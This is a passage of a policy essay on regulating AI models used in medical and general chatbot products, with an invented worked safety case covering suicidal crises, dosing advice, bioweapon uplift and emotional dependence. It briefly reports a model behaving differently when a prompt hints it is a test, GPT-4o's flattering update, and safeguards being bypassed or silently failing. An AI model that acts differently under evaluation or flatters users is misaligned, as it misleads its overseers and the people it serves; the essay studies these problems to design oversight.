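A product can also get worse while its model stays the same. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers degraded some of Claude's answers. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in reply to a question in English. The third, a bug in the software that translates the model's calculations for one type of chip, sometimes made the system drop the most likely next token.

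The misrouting began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Some users had far more trouble than others because the system tended to send a user's follow-up questions to the same wrong server. Anthropic's tests did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company said it would start running quality tests continuously on the servers customers use.

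Anthropic had not released a new model, so no regulator would have received an application. The same faults would have affected a device maker whose contract fixed the model version. Approval therefore has to cover the service that runs a model as well as its weights, and somebody has to keep checking that service.

### Checking every night without crying wolf

A maker can re-run its tests on a rented model every night, as Innolitics proposes, but with the usual 5% significance threshold it should expect about 18 false alarms a year. The stricter thresholds used in adaptive trials don't fit this monitoring well, because it has no planned end.

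Statisticians have another kind of test, which a maker can check after every result for as long as it likes. It works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a medical chatbot built on a rented model gave wrong advice in 2% of cases when the FDA authorised it, and its maker wants to know if the rate rises to 6%. The maker starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each new test case:

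- by 0.06/0.02 = 3 if the advice is wrong
- by 0.94/0.98 ≈ 0.959 if the advice is right

If the error rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 1 (0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959, allowing for rounding), so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. Likewise, if the maker raises the alarm when the score reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how often it checks.

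With 50 cases a night, an unchanged model makes about one mistake, and a night with one mistake multiplies the score by 0.39. If the model's error rate has risen to 6%, it makes about three mistakes a night, and a night with three multiplies the score by 3.8. A score starting at 1 would then pass 100 on the fourth night.

After 100 nights without a change, the score would be so close to zero that even a serious fault would take months to raise it again. The maker can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then happen eventually, but the maker can choose how often by setting the threshold. With a threshold of 18,250, they happen on average no more than once in 18,250 test cases, or once a year. The maker would still detect a rise to 6% in a little over a week.

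The maker needs a good estimate of the original 2% and should draw the nightly cases at random from a large private stock, because repeating the same 50 adds little information. The nightly test would still miss small or patchy faults. On any night in early August 2025, there was about a two-in-three chance that none of 50 requests to Sonnet 4 would have been misrouted.

This test also detects only the errors the maker scores. To detect other changes, a tester can compare the wording of many answers from the service with that of answers from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Of 31 commercial services offering the models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those produced with Meta's own weights. Such a difference may be harmless, since some companies compress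 a model to run it more cheaply, but it is a reason to repeat the safety tests.

### Building on another company's model

A company that builds a medical product on another company's model is responsible for changes it did not make and may not know about. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to generative devices in general. These run from only requiring the maker to document a change in its own quality system to requiring the agency's authorisation before the change is made.

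The device maker may also be unable to tell the FDA how the supplier trained the model or where it tends to fail. To address this, the agency has proposed a foundation model master file. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the FDA, and a device maker could refer to it in an application with the developer's permission. The FDA already accepts master files from suppliers of other components, who can explain trade secrets to the agency without revealing them to their customers.

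Hall Render lists what a file might hold:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- the uses the developer supports, and the model's known limitations and failures
- results on healthcare benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- safeguards, and whether the developer keeps logs that someone can audit
- the developer's commitments about updates

Several device makers could rely on one file, which would save them and the FDA from going over the same material repeatedly. The FDA would not be approving the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

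Filing would be voluntary, and Innolitics quotes the FDA as referring to developers' "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices probably bring in a small share of a large developer's revenue. A detailed account of the training data could be awkward for a company facing copyright claims, even if the FDA kept it confidential. Promising notice of updates would also limit how quickly the developer could change a model it sells to other customers. Innolitics thinks filing could still help a developer stand out from its competitors. This is plausible if device makers start to prefer suppliers that have filed, and the FDA could encourage them by asking for less evidence on products that use those suppliers.

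Even a complete file describes the model only as it was when the developer wrote the file. The commitments about updates are therefore the most valuable part, because without them a reviewer could be reading about a model the supplier has already replaced.

Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate now for a fixed version and notice of any change, rather than wait for master files. Hall Render adds audit rights and plans for service failures. Covington notes that the FDA has asked which contracts and technical controls would help makers detect and respond to a supplier's updates. A fixed version gives the maker time, but the supplier will eventually retire it. The notice period should be long enough for the maker to replace any evidence that no longer applies. Sixty days may be enough to repeat a benchmark and a study with volunteers, but it is far too short for a 24-week trial.

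A maker can get more control by downloading an open model and running it on its own servers, where no supplier can change or retire it. The maker would then be responsible for server faults like those Anthropic had, and might have to accept a less capable model. That tradeoff may well be worthwhile for a narrow product whose evidence includes an expensive trial.

### What a developer can reuse

Developers can reuse their methods much more safely than their results. A list of hazards remains useful after an update and usually gets longer. OpenAI, for example, added sycophancy to its list. Test suites, scoring rules and release procedures also remain useful. A regulator who has examined these methods once can limit the next review to what has changed in them. Records of how people use the product also carry over fairly well, because the same patients will keep asking about the same medicines.

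The developer has to produce the test results again, but most tests take little effort to repeat. It can rerun benchmarks and simulated conversations for every update, including those that look minor. GPT-4o's flattery came from changes that OpenAI had regarded as modest improvements. The developer should compare the results with those of both the latest version and the best version it has released, and withhold an update if the total loss since the best version exceeds the margin.

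Red-team results take more work to replace. The developer can quickly try all the old attacks on the new version, but resisting them is weak evidence that it will resist new ones, so skilled people need to attack any model with new abilities or safeguards afresh. The developer also has to check again how well its tests predict real behaviour. In peralice's small experiment, a hint that the prompt was a test made a large difference to Claude Fable 5.2 and almost none to Fable 5.1, so a correction worked out for the older model would have been wrong for the newer one.

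Trial results are the hardest evidence to apply to a new version, because a developer cannot repeat a trial for every update. A regulator could keep accepting a trial's result as long as the new version matches the old on measures that are easier to collect and that predicted patients' outcomes in the trial, such as whether users of a therapy chatbot kept practising the techniques it taught them. Researchers therefore need to collect both the measures and the outcomes from the start of the trial. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the measures may no longer predict outcomes. The regulator should then ask for a new trial, or at least a randomised comparison between the two versions during a staged release.

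## A safety case for a general conversational model, worked through

Suppose a developer wants approval for a chatbot that 100 million people will use each week. The safety case below is invented, and its thresholds and sample sizes are illustrative unless credited to a source. The developer can define the product, say how much harm is acceptable, and argue that the chatbot will stay within that limit. It can't start with an intended use, because people will use the chatbot for anything.

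### What the approval would cover

An approval that named only the model's weights would cover products that behave very differently from one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. When testers used the model through the API with no standing instructions, it responded appropriately from start to finish in 60% of these conversations. In the consumer app, which adds instructions, it did so in 94%.

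The developer therefore defines the product as:

- one fixed set of weights
- the exact standing instructions, and the versions of the filters that screen messages
- the rules for what the chatbot remembers between conversations, and for how long
- two tools, web search and file reading, with no power to buy things or control other software
- adult users, in the seven languages the developer has tested
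- a period of twelve months, after which the approval lapses unless the regulator renews it

Memory belongs on the list because warning signs can be spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes a model writes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT uses only when a serious concern arises. In the company's tests across multiple conversations, the update improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. A developer that later shortened the chatbot's memory to protect privacy might unintentionally weaken a safeguard.

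Limiting the approval to adults also requires evidence about minors. If 2% of users were under 18 despite the age checks, two million teenagers would be using a product not approved for them. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI applies stricter rules to teenagers and tests those rules separately. The developer here would have to do the same or show that its age checks work.

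### How much harm is acceptable

Companies have mostly avoided this question. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks they reviewed expressed risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. xAI, for example, specified a severity of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but no probability. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether xAI would accept a one in ten chance of such an attack or only one in a million.

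One possible standard is that the chatbot should be no worse than what people would otherwise use. European transport regulation has a similar rule for new systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues. This standard accounts for benefits, because a chatbot that sends more stroke patients to hospital than it wrongly reassures will do well. But the result depends on the comparator. Someone with chest pain might otherwise search the web, phone a nurse, do nothing or open a rival chatbot. If each developer compares its model with its rivals' latest models, the risk from all of them can rise without anyone noticing, much like bio-creep in drug trials. The regulator should therefore choose a comparator that doesn't change, such as a search engine with its AI summaries switched off.

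Another standard, from British safety regulation, requires a company to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". As Feakins and colleagues explain, the company may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose that connecting suicidal users to trained counsellors would cost $50 million a year and prevent 20 deaths, or $2.5 million for each death prevented. A regulator that valued preventing a death at $10 million would require it. The company could leave out a measure that cost $500 million and prevented one death. Under this standard, a developer that already beats the comparator must keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable, but the remaining risk may still be too high.

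The regulator can set an absolute ceiling on the risk of catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. The ceiling for this chatbot is a one in 10,000 chance per year that it makes a decisive contribution to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. If ten models were at the ceiling and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about one in 1,000 per year, so the regulator should also limit the total for the industry.

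The example uses the comparison for ordinary harms and the ceiling for catastrophic ones, and requires the developer to reduce both risks as far as reasonably practicable. The developer may propose how to measure each risk, but the regulator should set the limits after consulting the public. In aviation, likewise, the Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable, not the manufacturers. The legislature, however, should set the catastrophic ceiling, because an attack could kill people who had never used the chatbot.

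Some safety rules let a company offset a higher risk in one place with a lower risk in another. That would be unfair here, because good medical advice for one person doesn't compensate another whose suicidal crisis the chatbot mishandles. Benefits should therefore offset risks only within the same hazard. Needless refusals should count as a harm. Otherwise, a chatbot that refused every medical question would appear safe because it never gave dangerous advice. Legislators can weigh the benefits of general models as a whole when they set the ceiling on catastrophic risk.

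### A missed suicidal crisis

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that both figures could change materially, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. At the same rates, this chatbot would have 150,000 users a week in the first group and 70,000 in the second, with some overlap.

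The developer claims that the chatbot responds dangerously in fewer than 1% of conversations in which an adult shows explicit signs of suicidal planning. A response is dangerous if it describes a method, encourages suicide or never directs the user to human help. At a rate of 1%, 1,500 people a week would still receive a dangerous response if each had one such conversation, so the developer must also adopt any further safeguard that is reasonably practicable.

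The definition is narrow because clinicians disagree about what makes a good reply. Experts who rated replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A test can't establish a 1% failure rate if its graders disagree on a quarter of the replies. Clinicians will probably agree more often on whether a reply describes a method, but the developer would have to confirm this before the test.

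The argument is that the chatbot will do as well in use as it does on a fair sample of realistic conversations. For evidence, the developer assembles 3,000 long conversations, based on real ones used with permission, and has three clinicians grade each. If no more than 20 contain a dangerous response, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 92% of the time. If each reading takes ten minutes, the grading would take 1,500 hours, which a large developer could afford.

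Published tests don't yet meet this standard. OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 at 91% on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so neither score estimates performance in ordinary use. Anthropic's 94% score has a margin of error of seven percentage points. If that is a 95% confidence interval, it suggests a test of about 50 conversations, too few to distinguish a 90% success rate from 99%.

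A reviewer could raise three defeaters:

- The developer finds real crisis conversations with detection software, and the chatbot may miss the same crises that the software misses. To check, clinicians could read a random sample of conversations from users who agree to it. At OpenAI's rate, a week of conversations from 20,000 users would include about 30 people with explicit signs.
- Many users only hint at what they intend, and Anthropic says that their intentions are often genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which typically no single message reveals the danger. The developer needs a separate test and target for these, because its claim covers only explicit signs.
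- A good reply may not prevent a suicide. The 3,000 conversations are evidence about the chatbot's behaviour, and only a comparison group could show whether its users are more or less likely to survive.

The developer can therefore support the claim if it can show that clinicians agree on what is dangerous and if it can sample the crises its software misses. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined several mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding. Such cases may eventually provide transcripts with known outcomes, although they can't show how often those outcomes occur.

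### Dangerous medical advice

For medical advice, the developer claims that adults who consult the chatbot about symptoms will be at least as likely as adults who use a search engine to seek urgent care when they need it. It also claims that fewer than one in 10,000 of the chatbot's answers about doses will be dangerous.

To support the claim about decisions, the developer can repeat Bean and colleagues' randomised study with its finished product. Suppose 10% of people using a search engine wrongly decide to stay at home. If the chatbot is as good, a study with about 2,100 people in each group has a 90% chance of ruling out an error rate more than three percentage points higher. Paying participants at the original study's rate would cost about £9,500, plus the doctors' time.

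For questions about doses, the zero-failure bound requires 30,000 varied test conversations without a dangerous answer. A random sample would include few conversations involving pregnant women (600 if they made up 2% of it), so the developer should add more of these, as well as more involving children and people with kidney disease.

The tests may be faulty. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, on 3 September 2026 and corrected them 19 days later because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Reviewers should rerun some of the developer's tests themselves. Another reason to doubt the safety case is that people who are really ill may behave differently from volunteers reading about an illness. The developer can check this in a staged release by asking a sample of users, a week later, what they did and what happened.

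All these methods already exist, and the developer could finish the work before release within a few months. Good results would support the claim. But if users had a million conversations about doses a week, the claim would still allow up to 100 dangerous answers in that time, so the developer would also have to monitor for them.

### Help with a biological weapon

The developer has to show that the chatbot stays below the one-in-10,000 ceiling. If the chatbot matches today's best models, the developer can't argue that it lacks the necessary ability. An earlier version of Claude Mythos 5.1 (which has the same weights as Fable 5.1) scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with safeguards removed, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The company treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon.

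The evidence on ability is mixed. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model rated its help a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved experts meaningful time. They also found invented figures and errors of scale, which people without expertise were more likely to miss. In a defensive exercise about a crop disease, however, graders could not reliably tell the work of specialists from that of other biologists when both groups used the model. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

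The developer of the imagined chatbot therefore argues that its safeguards keep the risk low. It divides the yearly risk into three factors:

risk = serious attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the help makes the attack succeed

With ten attempts a year, a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 0.1% chance that the help is decisive, the risk is 10 × 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 10,000 a year, which just meets the ceiling. But if each factor could be five times higher or lower, the risk could be anywhere from one in 80 to one in 1.25 million.

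More evidence would narrow this range, but probably not enough. Intelligence agencies may know something about the number of attempts, but the developer doesn't. Red teams and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses can show how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, but a real attacker may be more skilled. To measure how much the chatbot helps, researchers could give novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. If 5% succeeded without the chatbot and 15% with it, a trial with about 140 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would then have to guess how well the harmless task represents making a real weapon.

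Several events would defeat the argument, including theft of the weights or a filter that stopped working without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's did for eleven months. Anthropic concludes that its safeguards make the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". That may well be right, but no one can convert that judgement into a figure of one in 10,000.

The developer cannot support the claim as written. The regulator could refuse approval, or it could require the developer to give detailed biology answers only to people whose identity and work it has checked. Restricting access in this way would probably lower the risk, though nobody could say exactly by how much. If the regulator then approved the chatbot, it should say publicly that it was relying on expert judgement and that the developer had not shown the ceiling was met.

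### Gradual emotional dependence

The figure for emotional attachment is also 0.15% of weekly users, which would be another 150,000 people here. The developer claims six months of heavy use does not raise users' loneliness by more than 0.1 standard deviations on an established questionnaire.

Tests of the chatbot's replies alone can't support this claim. OpenAI's update raised GPT-5's score on difficult conversations about emotional reliance from 50% to 97%. The score measures whether the model follows the company's rules, such as encouraging users to keep up their real relationships, but a user could read hundreds of such replies and still stop seeing friends.

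The evidence has to come from a trial in which the developer randomly assigns heavy users to the full chatbot or to a version without memory and with a daily time limit, then compares the two groups' loneliness, sleep and contact with other people. The trial needs about 2,100 people in each group to rule out a harm of 0.1 standard deviations. It should recruit heavy users because a group of that size drawn from all users would include only about three people with signs of heightened attachment, and even severe harm to them would barely change the average.

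A null result could mean that both versions were equally harmful, since the trial has no group without a chatbot. The developer could partly address this by paying a third group to avoid chatbots, although some would probably use one anyway. The most dependent users might leave the trial when they reached the time limit, so researchers would need to follow up everyone who left. Clinicians would have to be able to restore a participant's access if losing it caused distress.

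The developer could run this trial during a limited release, before offering the chatbot to all 100 million people. That extra evidence could support the claim, but only for six months of use. Nobody could know the effects of five years of use before release, so the developer should follow the participants for as long as they agree to it.

### Which updates reopen the case

The change plan has to cover the standing instructions as well as the model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found they responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the instructions in its app, so a careless edit to those instructions could bring the problem back.

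The developer also has to check every hazard after an update. OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 Instant at 0.844 out of 1 on difficult self-harm conversations, and two updates raised this to 0.937. Its later model GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on self-harm (0.934) but lower on extremism (0.906, down from 0.943). OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards because its tests and graders change. The developer should therefore keep old versions and run them on each new test.

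| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| New servers or screen layout | Rerun the automated tests and keep the existing case |
| New instructions or filters | Also have clinicians grade a new set of crisis conversations |
| Retraining without new abilities | Also repeat the red-teaming and release the update in stages |
| A new base model, new tools, longer memory or teenage users | Reopen every affected claim and wait for the regulator's approval |

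### When to restrict or withdraw the chatbot

The developer and the regulator agree the following thresholds before release, when neither knows which of them the chatbot will cross.

| Hazard | Restrict the chatbot if | Withdraw it if |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal crisis | Clinicians find 16 or more dangerous responses in a weekly sample of 1,000 crisis conversations; an earlier version takes over such conversations | The earlier version also crosses the threshold |
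| Medical advice | Two serious injuries follow the same kind of answer; the developer blocks that subject within a day | Dangerous answers continue after two weeks of attempted fixes; the developer withdraws all health advice |
| Biological weapon | Someone finds a reliable way past the safeguards; the developer suspends detailed biology answers the same day | The developer can't close the gap within three days |
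| Emotional dependence | An interim trial result suggests harm, or the share of users with signs of attachment rises by half; the developer limits memory and daily use | The full trial confirms harm that those limits do not remove |

The threshold of 16 allows for chance variation in the weekly count. If the true rate of dangerous responses were 0.5%, clinicians would find about five in a typical week and 16 or more about once in 14,000 weeks. If the rate rose to 2%, they would find 16 or more in 84% of weeks.

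The developer must keep an earlier approved version running, or it will be reluctant to withdraw a faulty one. If it withdraws the product because users have become emotionally dependent on it, it should do so gradually. It should also name the person who makes these decisions, since Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often leave this unclear. The regulator needs its own legal power to order a restriction or withdrawal, because the developer loses money whenever it crosses a threshold.

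### Paying reviewers to break the case

Independent reviewers look for defeaters, using the full safety case, the raw test transcripts, the finished product and a version without safeguards. The regulator chooses them and pays them from a fee charged to all developers, so no reviewer depends on the company under review. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open problem how to give outsiders enough access without risking misuse or the loss of trade secrets. Reviewers could work on the developer's premises under government security rules, at least for the biological evidence.

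At Barrett and colleagues' pace, eight people would need about two months of full-time work to criticize all four claims once, so the developer should give them drafts before training ends.

Two teams working separately could also estimate how many faults they had missed. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, which suggests that its 15 are about half of all faults, for a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other too.

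Reviewers should also check whether different pieces of evidence share a weakness. For example, the developer uses the same detection software to choose crisis conversations for the test and for weekly monitoring. If the software misses crises among speakers of one language, the results of both will look better than they should.

### Organising the case by hazard

The hardest objection to answer is that no safety case can cover a general model. People use these models for tasks as varied as writing contracts, planning funerals and raising children. A single claim that the chatbot is safe for every use will be too vague to test, and a developer who argues for each use separately will never finish.

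The developer can avoid this choice by organising the case by hazard. The possible uses have no limit, but many of them can lead to the same harm. The model may state a dangerous dose when a user asks about an illness, a recipe or a character in a novel, and one claim about dangerous doses covers all three. The developer then has to search for that hazard across different kinds of conversation, which is difficult but finite.

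This reply depends on a good list of hazards. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before its flattering update in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues found that no company had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide which hazards belong in a safety case. The regulator should decide, and anyone should be able to propose an addition. Each month, reviewers could also read 3,000 random conversations, with users' permission, without looking for any particular hazard. They would have about a 95% chance of finding a problem that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, provided they could recognise it.

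Even a long list of hazards would leave out many small harms, such as mediocre legal advice or a dull speech. Regulators should therefore state in the approval which hazards the developer has addressed, and should not call the chatbot "safe" without qualification.

The ratings below assume that the chatbot meets each limit. "Supportable now" means the developer could prove this within months using existing methods.

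| Claim | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of responses to explicit signs of suicidal planning are dangerous | Supportable with extra evidence | Clinicians must agree on what is dangerous, and the developer must sample crises that its software misses |
| Users' decisions about urgent care are no worse than with a search engine, and fewer than one in 10,000 answers about doses are dangerous | Supportable now | A randomised study and 30,000 varied tests are affordable |
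| The yearly chance of decisive help with a mass-casualty biological attack is below one in 10,000 | Not supportable | Nobody can estimate the number of attempts, or their chance of success, closely enough |
| Six months of heavy use does not raise loneliness by more than 0.1 standard deviations | Supportable with extra evidence | The developer must complete a six-month randomised trial in heavy users |
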